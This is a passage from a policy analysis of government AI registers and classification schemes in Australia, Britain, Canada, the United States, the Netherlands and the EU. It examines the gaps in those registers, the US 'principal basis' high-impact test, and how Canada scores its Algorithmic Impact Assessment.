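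Australia's approach loses the most information because each statement covers a whole agency. An agency with one harmless tool and one dangerous one writes a single statement about both, and it needn't name either. The policy doesn't cover the defence portfolio or the intelligence agencies. Weatherall and colleagues place the Department of Veterans' Affairs in the defence portfolio and therefore regard its statement as voluntary. If they are right, the department was free to drop "decision making" from its list of AI uses this year, and could withdraw the statement altogether.

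### Questions that registers don't ask

Das and Guha made the widest comparison of these registers so far. They gathered 8,368 records covering 72 countries from national registers and two international collections, and matched the registers' differing questions to 23 common fields. Every register listed each system's name and the organisation responsible. Most also described the system and its stage of development.

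Questions that would help someone challenge a system were rare. Das and Guha found questions about appeals only in the US inventory. They found questions about risks only in the Dutch and US registers, about the legal basis only in the French and Dutch registers, and about evaluation by outsiders only in the French and US registers.

Das and Guha's count of registers that cover appeals and risks looks wrong for Britain. The GOV.UK Chat record has a field for each, and the ATRS guidance explains how to fill in both. Das and Guha may have worked from summary data instead of the full records, which would also explain why they found the British records almost perfectly complete. On a corrected count, at least two registers cover appeals and three cover risks. These are still a small minority, so their main finding holds.

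The lack of a question about legal basis is a serious gap because public bodies may act only where the law gives them a power. The GOV.UK Chat record gives the size of the system's database, 36.9 gigabytes, but not the legal power GDS relies on to run the system.

A longer form doesn't necessarily produce more information. The US inventory covers 21 of the 23 fields, but agencies filled in only 55% of them on average. Argentina's covers five and is complete. Germany, an extreme case, has no mandatory federal register. Peljto and colleagues turned a 2025 proposal for one into a checklist and used it to audit two existing platforms.

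One of these, the Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI possibilities"), lists federal AI systems that agencies submit voluntarily. It had 115 active systems in May 2026. It also had a field for data protection impact assessments, but the field was empty, with no explanation, for every system the researchers analysed. The other platform mainly displays research and industrial projects and has no information on risk.

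The German audit acknowledges that its checklist gives every item equal weight, so a missing agency logo counts as much as a missing assessment of fundamental rights. The overall scores therefore mean little, but the individual gaps it found are useful.

### Systems and agencies that are missing

Nobody has a complete list of government AI to check a register against, so Das and Guha compared national registers with Public Sector Tech Watch, a European collection. That collection had 135 British entries and the ATRS repository had 133, but the researchers could confirm only six systems in both. Different names and definitions will have hidden some matches, but the overlap would be far larger if both lists were nearly complete.

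In Canada, 42 of the more than 200 federal departments and agencies appear on the register. Some of the others may have nothing to report. Das and colleagues also looked for Chinook, a tool that the immigration department uses to process visas and permits for visitors, students and workers. Critics have raised concerns about it for years. No entry has that name, and the researchers could not tell whether the department had left it out or described it under another one. Either way, a rejected visa applicant would have trouble learning about Chinook from the register.

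Two teams counted missing AI transparency statements from Australian government bodies and got different results. Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, searched the websites of 173 eligible bodies in November 2025 and found 101 statements, which left 72 bodies without one. Weatherall and colleagues collected 110 statements, some of them voluntary, and identified only 30 bodies that might be breaking the rule that requires one. Much of the difference probably arises because Pan and colleagues treated every body separately and required a clearly titled statement, while Weatherall and colleagues set aside bodies that another agency's statement might cover. The figure of 30 is safer for judging compliance.

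After Weatherall and colleagues published early results in October 2025, the Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the policy, shared its list of 92 bodies with them. They understood the agency to consider all 92 compliant. The list included the Australian National Preventive Health Agency, which ceased operations in 2014, according to the government's own directory. The researchers could find neither a statement nor a website for it.

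A breach of the Australian policy has no formal consequences. Weatherall and colleagues doubt that a court would enforce the policy, because Australian judges are reluctant to grant remedies for breaches of policy, as opposed to legislation.

The definition of AI can also keep a system off the register. Australian agencies generally count software as AI only if it infers how to produce its output, so they leave out programs that follow fixed rules. The tax office explicitly excludes them. Pan and colleagues point out that an agency could use machine learning to find rules in old data, write those rules into an ordinary program and then not report it. The program would still reproduce any bias in that data.

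### What readers can do with an entry

The Australian statements are short, with a median of 498 words, but hard to read. Pan and colleagues applied a standard readability formula and got a median school grade of about 14, which means some college education and is as difficult as the privacy policies of popular phone apps. All 101 statements cover compliance with regulations, but about a quarter contain nothing on how AI affects the public.

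A statement can be clear but uninformative. The Australian standard tells agencies to classify any use in which people "may directly interact with, or be significantly impacted by, AI" without human review. The Treasury answers that it has no such use. This could mean that the public never encounters its AI, that the AI affects people only slightly, or that it affects them significantly but a human steps in. Weatherall and colleagues found that 19 of the 110 statements repeat or paraphrase the standard in this way. They attribute this to the standard's drafting, which combines several questions. Another 14 statements don't address human oversight, and half of those come from agencies that use AI.

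Registers are also meant to build trust, but the evidence that they do is poor. BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, the public engagement study behind the ATRS, found that publishing this information might raise understanding and trust slightly. Participants wanted all of it to be available, but expected journalists and researchers to read it for them. In *Working in the open*, the Government Digital Service lists a March 2026 evaluation of the records' effect on public trust. It says the evaluation "provided insights" but doesn't report them. The evaluation's method is described as an analysis of published records, which seems a poor way to measure public trust.

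Critics argue that registers can do harm by making governments look accountable when they are not. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen called this risk "ethics theater" in an early critique of the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers, cited by Peljto and colleagues. The two cities had listed mostly uncontroversial uses and left out sensitive areas such as welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. Das and colleagues make a similar criticism of Canada's register, whose entries focus on efficiency and rarely mention error, training or officials' discretion.

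The researchers read and coded the register's entries, which is a good way to show what departments leave out. But they did not study the people who use the register, so their evidence does not support the claim that it creates a false sense of security.

A register can be defended against these critics because it gives journalists, litigants and legislators a place to start. For example, if a lawyer's client has lost a benefit and the tool involved has an ATRS record, the lawyer can learn the tool's name, who is responsible for it and whether a data protection assessment exists, and then request that assessment. Without the record, she might not know that a tool was involved. This defence applies only to tools that departments list, and the contentious ones may well be the most likely to be missing.

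Peljto and colleagues report a 2024 study by the researcher Nieuwenhuizen, in which Dutch oversight bodies and watchdogs found the published information of limited use. More than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing, and only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. But Nieuwenhuizen also found that filling in the form, which she called a "meaningful box-ticking exercise", made civil servants ask whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing its risks.

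None of these studies documents a case in which a register entry led a government to correct a tool, but a Dutch example shows how it might happen. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines one city's entry for Avola, a rules-based tool that helps caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. The researchers worked with eight people: four from the municipality, two from an ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations.

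The entry recorded that the city had completed a data protection assessment and a fundamental rights assessment, but not what either had found. The ombudsman and civil society participants considered this clearly insufficient. City staff then let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment. In answer to a question about how the city measured Avola's errors, someone had written that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. The city was not tracking Avola's error rate, and readers of the register could not have known this because the entry said only "Yes" about the assessment.

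## How US agencies decide which systems need safeguards

US agencies must state in the federal register of AI uses, called the inventory, whether each use is *high-impact*. That classification determines which safeguards the use needs and how much the agency must disclose about it. If an agency wrongly leaves a tool out of the category, the public loses both the safeguards and much of the information that might have exposed the mistake.

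US agencies decide which AI systems need safeguards under memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025 by Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and management. In the memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, Vought (2025) tells agencies to adopt AI faster and to put safeguards on uses that could seriously affect people. He rescinded a 2024 Biden administration memorandum that had separate categories for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, and merged the two into a single high-impact category that covers much the same effects. M-25-21 was still in force in August 2026, when Kupor (2026) gave agencies guidance on applying it in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*.

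### The "principal basis" test

AI is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect any of these:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, credit, jobs and similar programmes
- access to critical government services
- health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including sensitive government information

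These effects cover most government decisions that anyone would want to contest, so arguments about classification are mostly about the meaning of "principal basis". Vought does not define the phrase, but he states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so an agency can't exempt a tool just by having an official sign off its output. A footnote adds that AI can contribute to a decision on one of these subjects without being high-impact, if its output isn't a principal basis for the decision. A tool that finds a document for an official is an easy example, but one that tells her what the document means is much harder to classify.

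The memorandum lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include deciding benefit claims, detecting fraud against government services, hiring federal staff, identifying criminal suspects, diagnosing patients and assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals who want to enter the country. The wording is partly circular, because the presumption covers only AI "that serves as a principal basis for an agency decision or action". An agency could argue that its AI does not serve as a principal basis, so the presumption does not apply. Kupor avoids this problem by looking first at the subject of the use and then at the AI's role in the decision.

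An official can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the use doesn't meet the definition. The chief AI officer can reverse that conclusion at any time and must show the explanation to OMB on request. The agency must also publish a summary with its reasons, but it doesn't need outside approval.

To decide which AI systems need safeguards, the Energy Department wrote a checklist, while the Transportation Department consults a committee on safety, rights and security, according to FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump*. Intelligence agencies do not have to classify their uses of AI, and the memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems.

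### One summarising tool, two uses

Suppose a federal benefits office gives its staff a tool that summarises documents. At first they use it on notes from their own meetings. That use is not on the list and does not support any decision about anyone's benefits, so it needs none of the safeguards.

Then a backlog builds up, and a manager has the tool summarise 900 claims and rank them from strongest to weakest. Deciding benefit claims is on the list, so the office must now presume that the use is high-impact. Whether it can rebut the presumption depends on what staff do with the ranking.

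| What staff do | Is the ranking a principal basis? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read every file in full and ignore the ranking | No | The office can rebut the presumption in writing |
| Refuse the bottom 300 claims after a glance at the summaries | Yes, even if a person signs every refusal | High-impact |
| Read every file in full, in the order of the ranking | Open to argument | Probably high-impact |

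Ranking the files should count as a high-impact use even if staff base each decision on the file alone, because the rule covers actions as well as decisions. Making someone wait six months for rent money has a material effect on her, and the ranking is the main reason she waits. Agencies don't apply this reasoning consistently. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, found that agencies had given the high-impact label to almost half of the tools that sort or prioritise cases.

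As with the Australian grants official's assistant, nobody may notice that the tool is being used for a new purpose. Vought counts a change of purpose as a "significant modification", which requires a new assessment. But that duty is part of the impact assessment for high-impact AI, and a tool first used for meeting notes never had such an assessment.

### What a high-impact tool needs

If the ranking is high-impact, the office must do seven things:

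1. Test the tool before using it. If the vendor keeps the model secret, the office can send it questions and study the answers.
2. Complete an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review it, and an official must sign to accept the risk.
3. Monitor the tool for harm, and for changes in the tool or in how staff use it.
4. Train the staff who act on its output.
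5. Provide suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".
7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

The qualifications leave agencies a lot of discretion. Vought states that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant who thinks the office has abused that discretion would need to rely on some other law.

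Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the seven practices in place. They must "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that does not comply. A pilot is exempt if it is small and short, the chief AI officer certifies it, and, when possible, people can choose whether to take part. Agencies should still apply the practices to exempt pilots where practicable.

The chief AI officer can also waive particular practices, on the grounds that they would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". A waiver takes more work than finding that the tool is not high-impact. The officer must decide on the waiver personally, report it to OMB within 30 days and certify it again every year, whereas the finding removes all seven practices and OMB may never ask to see the document supporting it.

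It is therefore unsurprising that waivers are rare. FedScoop read about 20 agencies' compliance plans in 2025, and none of the agencies explicitly reported approving one. This is poor evidence that agencies apply the safeguards in full, since an agency can avoid them more easily without a waiver.

### Three releases of the inventory

Das and colleagues compared the inventory's 2023, 2024 and 2025 releases. Entries rose from 710 to 2,133 and then to 3,611. Entries have no permanent identifiers and agencies often rename their tools, so the researchers matched entries by title and description and checked the less certain pairs by hand. They found 1,332 uses that appeared in both 2024 and 2025, but may have missed tools whose descriptions had changed a lot.

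In 2024, agencies classified 272 of these uses as rights-impacting, safety-impacting or both. In 2025, 44 of them, about one in six, were no longer in the top category.

| Classification in 2025 | Uses | Must the agency give a reason? |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact | 228 | No |
| Presumed high-impact, but determined not to be | 16 | Yes |
| Not high-impact | 28 | No |

Of the 28 uses that went straight to "not high-impact", 18 have no explanation. In the other direction, 13 uses that agencies had put in neither category in 2024 became high-impact. Some of the downgrades may well be correct, since the 2024 classifications could have been too cautious. But without an explanation, readers can't tell whether an agency was correcting a classification or avoiding safeguards.

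The reasons that agencies did give often explain little. The Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries in the "presumed" category, restating the definition of high-impact AI and asserting that the tool doesn't meet it. One of these tools was LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial service for searching records. The department described the tool's outputs in the same words in both years but moved it out of the top category.

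Two parts of the Justice Department also disagreed about PATTERN, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending. The Office of Justice Programs classified it as high-impact and the Bureau of Prisons did not, although the list of uses presumed to be high-impact explicitly includes determinations related to recidivism.

Das and colleagues also checked what agencies disclosed in their entries for high-impact tools already in use. Agencies left the question about potential impacts blank in 102 of these entries (44.9%). In only 18.1% did they report having established training for the tool's operators.

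Much of this apparent government-wide failure comes from Veterans Affairs, which left 94 of the 102 blanks on impacts and answered none of the questions about training. A blank doesn't prove that nobody had assessed the tool. Without those 94 entries, only about 6% of the answers on impacts would be missing, and about 31% of entries would report established training. But 31% is still low for tools that staff were already using to make important decisions. Every Justice Department entry described its training as still in progress.

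Some of the answers agencies gave were little more informative than blanks. For a résumé-screening tool already in use, the Department of Homeland Security answered that it would identify potential impacts during the impact assessment, which the rule requires before use. OMB had also removed a 2024 question on whether a tool could act without direct human involvement, so readers of the 2025 release are less likely to learn whether anyone checks the output.

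### Why Copilot has no account of each use

In the 2024 inventory, agencies marked which entries were common commercial tools. In 2025, OMB moved these tools to a separate file, in which each agency states once whether it uses commercial AI for each of 20 tasks, such as summarising long reports. Microsoft Copilot was named there by 37 of 45 agencies. Das and colleagues found no questions in the file about the data involved or who oversees each use.

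This arrangement saves a lot of paperwork, and no agency could reasonably write an entry for every prompt. It probably also records AI use at more agencies. The share of agencies that reported using commercial AI to summarise long reports rose from 39.0% to 86.7%, partly because answering had become so easy.

But if the benefits office's summarising tool were Copilot, it could appear in the file as a single "yes", whether staff used it on meeting notes or on claims. The ranking would get its own entry only if somebody recognised it as a separate use and reported it.

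### The April 2026 deadline

For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had met the deadline. By then, Veterans Affairs had completed the fields on safeguards for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It had also retired four others or moved them back to development. This is roughly what the rule intends, although a completed field can't show how good the underlying work was.

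The Energy Department reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as not high-impact just as the safeguards fell due. A general office assistant may never have belonged in the high-impact category, but the department did not respond to questions about the change.

The Energy Department also had one of the few waivers in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The waiver excused the tool from independent review, even though the department had not classified the tool as high-impact and so did not need one.

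NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that monitoring was unfinished and that nobody had completed an independent review. The Environmental Protection Agency's only deployed high-impact use also failed to meet the requirements. Unless an exemption applied, both agencies should have stopped using these tools until they complied. The memorandum sets no penalty for agencies that keep using them.

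The Department of Homeland Security had not published an update. A partial government shutdown had restricted its work for more than 50 days, which partly excuses this. But the department had a year's notice, and agencies had been working towards similar safeguards since March 2024.

### The Homeland Security inventory

In its January 2026 inventory, the Department of Homeland Security classified 51 active AI uses as high-impact and listed another 46 that were presumed high-impact but determined not to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. Many of those 46 belonged to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) or Customs and Border Protection.

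One of them is ELITE, a generative AI tool from Palantir that helps deportation officers extract information from criminal records and warrants. The department reasons that ELITE's outputs are only standardised addresses, which are not a principal basis for any decision with significant effects. That is plausible if the decision is whether someone may stay in the country, but much less convincing if the action is going to a house to arrest someone, because a wrong address could send officers to the wrong family.

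Even a correct classification did not guarantee safeguards. The department classified Mobile Fortify, an app that compares people's faces and fingerprints with government records, as high-impact. ICE had been using the app since May 2025, but by January 2026 it had not finished the impact assessment or set up a fail-safe or an appeal process.

The department finally updated its inventory in July, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* compared the two versions. The department had now generally completed the sections on safeguards, but some of the other changes were harder to defend:

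- Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the information on safeguards that it had already published.
- ICE moved a licence plate tool back to a pilot, which can exempt it from the seven practices, although the tool had been operating since September 2025.
- ICE had been using a translation tool in immigration interviews since June 2025, but the January inventory listed it as not yet deployed.

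Other changes were improvements. The department gave a specific reason for downgrading a visa database and raised an airport security tool to high-impact. ICE retired Hurricane Score, which since 2019 had rated how likely people were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. According to Das and colleagues, the department had said in the 2025 inventory release that the law barred appeals against the score, though a year earlier it had reported an established process for contesting it.

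In October, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concluded that the department and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. The unexplained downgrade and the late disclosure of the translation tool support that conclusion. But critics could identify both problems only because the department publishes an inventory and had made a mid-year revision, which OMB encourages but does not require.

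### The case for a narrow category

Agencies can reasonably argue for keeping the high-impact category small. Applying all seven practices to a tool that tidies up job advertisements is a lot of work, and it leaves reviewers less time for facial recognition. Vought also tells agencies to match safeguards to the expected risk.

The Office of Personnel Management, the federal personnel office, makes this argument most fully. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, its chief information officer, Starr, describes agencies as "overly cautious" because they often assumed that any AI in hiring was high-impact. An employee who tries a new tool risks blame if it goes wrong, while the benefits go to others. Caution also harms applicants, since federal hiring takes 87 days on average and some applicants take another job while they wait.

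OPM's director, Scott Kupor, issued the August 2026 memorandum to help these agencies proceed. He argues that AI is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result, because the official's own review justifies the decision. On this reading, a tool that summarises a résumé against the job's requirements will usually not count as a principal basis. Even a tool that ranks applicants may not count as one, if an official can trace each score to the agreed criteria and the applicant's own answers.

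Kupor's conditions are that the official should be able to reach the same result from the source documents and that the agency should check the tool's accuracy on samples. If officials just approve what the AI produces, the use is high-impact regardless of the written procedure. He also keeps other duties in place, such as checking that the tool correctly applies the legal preference for veterans.

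These conditions conflict with the reason for buying the tool. Much of the time AI saves comes from officials reading less, but the exemption depends on their reading the underlying record. An official with 300 applications and an 80-day target has a strong incentive to rely on the summaries and write that she reviewed everything. The agency would then lack both the independent review that justified the exemption and the safeguards that apply without it.

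In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the memo's clearer instructions but objected that a tool can strongly influence an outcome without counting as high-impact. He also pointed out that labeling a tool high-impact doesn't prohibit its use. Kupor reminds agencies of this in the memo.

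An agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, can independently check these judgements. Managers at the Small Business Administration decided that their pilot of a Palantir tool to detect fraud in pandemic loans was not high-impact. The agency's inspector general disagreed, as FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports. The inspector general had the better argument, because fraud detection is presumed to be high-impact and the tool could flag particular loans as fraudulent. The agency accepted the recommendation to improve how it identifies high-impact uses. It had not listed the pilot in its inventory, so the public could not have raised the objection.

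A narrow category would be easier to defend if agencies had to justify each exclusion properly. Das and colleagues recommend that whenever a use enters or leaves the category, the agency publish the evidence it considered and state whether the tool changed or only the criteria did. This would take a few sentences per tool, a small burden compared with applying seven safeguards.

### The European exception

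The EU AI Act has a similar exception in Article 6(3). A system intended for one of the sensitive uses in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence decisions. It must also have a limited role, such as performing a narrow procedural task or preparatory work for an assessment. The provider, often a company, makes this judgement and must document it before putting the system on the market, whereas in the United States the agency that uses the tool decides.

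The European exception has a firmer limit, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk. While the benefits office's tool only summarised claims, its provider might call that work preparatory. Once the tool ranked claimants by their personal circumstances, it would almost certainly be profiling them, which would make it high-risk even with human review. National authorities can also overrule a provider's classification and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The high-risk duties have been postponed and have not yet started, so it is too early to know how often providers will rely on the exception.

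## Impact assessments before a system is used

Canadian officials classify a system by filling in a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), and the score determines which safeguards the system needs. They don't have to decide whether an AI output is a "principal basis" for a decision. A US agency, by contrast, classifies a tool first and must assess its impact only if the tool is high-impact.

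The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019, requires a senior official to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) and publish the results before a system goes into production. The directive is government policy, not an Act of Parliament. The Secretariat supports the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that sets management rules for federal departments.

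### Which systems need an AIA

According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers about 97 institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt because of its founding statute, so the directive does not cover its tax decisions, which affect nearly every adult in the country. The directive also excludes national security systems, though the Secretariat encourages departments to follow as much of it as they safely can.

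The directive applies to *administrative decisions*, meaning those that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. A system needs an AIA if it makes or supports such a decision at any point, even if an officer makes the final decision. This test is much broader than the American one. The Secretariat's examples include a system that summarizes a client's information for the officer who decides eligibility, and a chatbot that recommends a course of action to officers. A pilot also needs an AIA if its output contributes to decisions about real people.

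The directive does not cover drafting, brainstorming or summarising news articles. It also does not cover simple legal rules that need no judgement, such as a minimum age of 18.

Canada treats some tools more strictly than Australia does. Veterans Affairs Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026) covers the Claim Summary Tool, which condenses long medical and service files for staff who decide disability claims. The tool closely resembles the Australian Claims Document Reader, and both departments stress that their tool doesn't make decisions. The Canadian department still had to publish an algorithmic impact assessment, while its Australian counterpart describes its own AI use as analytics and workplace productivity.

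### From answers to a level

In May 2026, Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment questionnaire had 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the measures a department takes to reduce risk. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* lists the maximum points for each area.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
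| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Add up the risk points to get the *raw impact score*.
2. Add up the mitigation points to get the *mitigation score*.
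3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum (62 of the 77 points), take 15% off the raw impact score. Otherwise, leave it alone.
4. Express the result as a percentage of 169. Up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high), and anything above that is Level IV (very high).

Data questions carry slightly more weight than questions about impact. A system that scored the maximum on every impact question and zero on everything else would have 52 points out of 169, or 31%, and be placed in Level II. No real system would score this way, but the example shows how much the level depends on matters other than harm.

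Officials who don't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but not for risk questions, where a department's ignorance about its own system counts as low risk.

### What each level requires

The table gives the main safeguards in the directive's 2023 text. A deputy head is a department's most senior civil servant.

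| Safeguard | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice wherever people use the service | Notice, plus published details of the system | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | General account of common results, published | Individual explanation with each refusal | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
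| Human decision | Not required | Not required | A person makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) to extend notice to Level I and to require a senior official's approval at the two lower levels. It kept the rule that a person must make the final decision only at Levels III and IV. *Policy Summer Reading List*, a notice by the advertising trade body IAB Canada, confirms that the Secretariat later updated the directive. The wording now in force may differ from both the earlier directive and the proposal.

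Some duties apply at every level. Departments must test for bias, monitor results, consult their lawyers and tell people how to challenge a decision.

### A pay assistant's score

Public Services and Procurement Canada handles pay for federal employees and has a large backlog of cases, many of them caused by the Phoenix pay system. It built a prototype AI assistant that gathers the data on a case, compares it with the pay rules and writes a summary with recommendations. A compensation agent then decides what to do. The department began with "acting" cases more than a year old, in which someone temporarily fills a higher-paid job.

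The department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* shows the points for each answer on an older version of the questionnaire. An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* lists maximums of 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points.

| Risk area | Points | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 8 | Public scrutiny, vulnerable clients, need for new policy authority |
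| Algorithm | 0 | Neither secret nor hard to explain |
| Impact | 15 | The assistant makes assessments that need judgement |
| Data | 31 | Personal information, several sources, links to other IT systems, images and video |
| **Raw impact score** | **54** | |

The mitigation score was 38 out of 46, or 83%, so the project qualified for the deduction. Taking 15% off 54 leaves 45.9, which the form rounds to 46. That is about 36% of 126, so the assistant is at Level II. Without the deduction it would have scored 43%, which is also Level II.

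The department therefore had to give notice, get one expert to review the system and explain refusals to the people affected. It did not need the deputy head's approval. The department chose to have agents make every decision, although Level II would have allowed the assistant to decide cases alone.

The department got one mitigation point for answering that it would keep information in a closed system, with no connection to the internet or "any other system". But it had already answered that the assistant would interface with other IT systems and take data from a connected device, so these answers can't all be right. Without that point, the mitigation score would have been 37, barely above the 36.8 needed for the deduction.

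The project also received the deduction without planning any recourse process for people who want to challenge a decision. The department reported a moderate impact on health and well-being because the assistant would make agents' work less tedious. It reported little or no impact on economic interests and wrote about savings and faster service. In both answers, the department left out the harm that a wrong recommendation could do to an employee who has already waited a year for the right pay.

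An earlier version of the form, also by Public Services and Procurement Canada, had the same raw score of 54. According to the department's *GC HR and Pay* page, the first version accompanied testing with synthetic data in April 2024, and the second accompanied testing with production data that August. Using real employees' pay records for the first time was surely the riskiest step so far, but a reader who compared only the totals would conclude that nothing important had changed. The first form may have described the system as the department planned it, in which case its score was already correct.

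### How the deduction can lower a level

The deduction made no difference to the pay assistant's level, but it can change the level of a tool that scores near a boundary. Suppose a tool that assesses claims for housing support has a raw score of 54%, and its department has 61 of 77 mitigation points, just short of the 80% needed for the deduction. The tool stays at 54%, which is Level III, so a person must make the final decision on every claim and the deputy head must approve the tool.

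Now suppose the department promises one more measure, which adds one mitigation point and brings its total to 62. The tool's score falls by 15% of its value, to 45.9%, and the tool drops to Level II. It may now refuse claims without a person's involvement, and the deputy head no longer has to approve it.

Good mitigation answers lower a project from Level III to Level II if its raw score is between 51% and about 58%, and from Level IV to Level III if its raw score is between 76% and about 88%. A project with such answers stays at Level IV only if its raw score is about 89% or higher, so the top level is very hard to reach.

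The Secretariat's motive for the deduction is reasonable, since it encourages departments to adopt good practices. But the measures that earn the points don't replace the safeguards that the deduction removes. An audit log helps an investigator find out why the housing tool refused a claim, but it doesn't ensure that a person reads the claimant's file before the refusal. The deduction would be easier to defend if it could reduce paperwork but never remove the requirement for a human decision.

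### The Dutch and European assessments

The Dutch Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment guides a discussion among the people responsible for an algorithm, including managers, lawyers and data specialists, and has no score. Researchers at Utrecht University wrote it for the interior ministry in 2021. The first three parts cover why the organisation wants the algorithm, what data and methods it uses, and how staff will use the output. In the fourth part, the team identifies which fundamental rights the algorithm affects and how seriously. The team then considers whether the algorithm would achieve its aim, whether something less intrusive would work, and whether the benefit justifies the harm.

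A Dutch team can conclude from its assessment that a project should not go ahead. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment always assigns an impact level, and even a score of 100% only means Level IV. The Treasury Board could refuse to approve such a system, but no score obliges it to. In its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Treasury Board Secretariat proposed a separate list of unacceptable uses, such as police action against someone based only on an AI-predicted probability of crime.

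The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) will be a legal duty. Article 27 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies to public bodies that deploy high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. It also applies to private firms that provide public services, and to firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The deployer must describe:

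- how it will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and what specific harms they may suffer
- who will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints

The deployer must send the results to the national authority that supervises the market, using a template from the Commission's AI Office, but doesn't have to wait for approval. Lawmakers postponed Article 27 along with other high-risk duties, so it applies to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027.

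All three overlap with the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already requires.

| | Canada's AIA | Dutch assessment | FRIA | DPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must do it | Federal departments, for systems that make or support administrative decisions | No general legal duty | Public bodies and some firms, for most Annex III systems | Any organisation whose use of personal data is likely to pose a high risk |
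| Main subject | Risks of automating a decision, and planned safeguards | Purpose, data, use and effect on rights | Harm to affected groups in one particular use | Necessity and risks of using personal data |
| Who receives it | The public | The organisation itself | The market surveillance authority | The organisation; it consults the data protection regulator if high risk remains |
| Publication | Required | Voluntary | A summary in the EU database, except in policing and migration | Not required |
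| Timing | Start of design, and again before production | Before and during development | Before first use | Before the organisation starts using the data |

A DPIA formally covers risks to people's rights and freedoms, so a careful one could include much of what belongs in a FRIA. Under Article 27, the FRIA only needs to add to what the DPIA already covers. But only the use of personal data triggers a DPIA, and some harmful decisions involve hardly any.

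The village sports club's grant application might contain no personal data except the treasurer's name and phone number, so a DPIA would have little to examine. The FRIA would not apply, because the benefits in Annex III are for individuals. The AIA probably would, since Canada counts businesses as clients and includes grants in the questionnaire's list of decisions. All four assessments could apply to a disabled woman's housing claim.

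### Why generative AI is hard to assess this way

An official who fills in an AIA has to describe the decision the system will support, which is easy for a tool that summarises disability claims but much harder for a staff assistant. If the grants official worked in Ottawa, the directive would cover her use of the assistant to judge the club's application. But her department would have acquired the assistant for drafting, which needs no AIA, and she is unlikely to stop work and wait for a senior official to assess one prompt.

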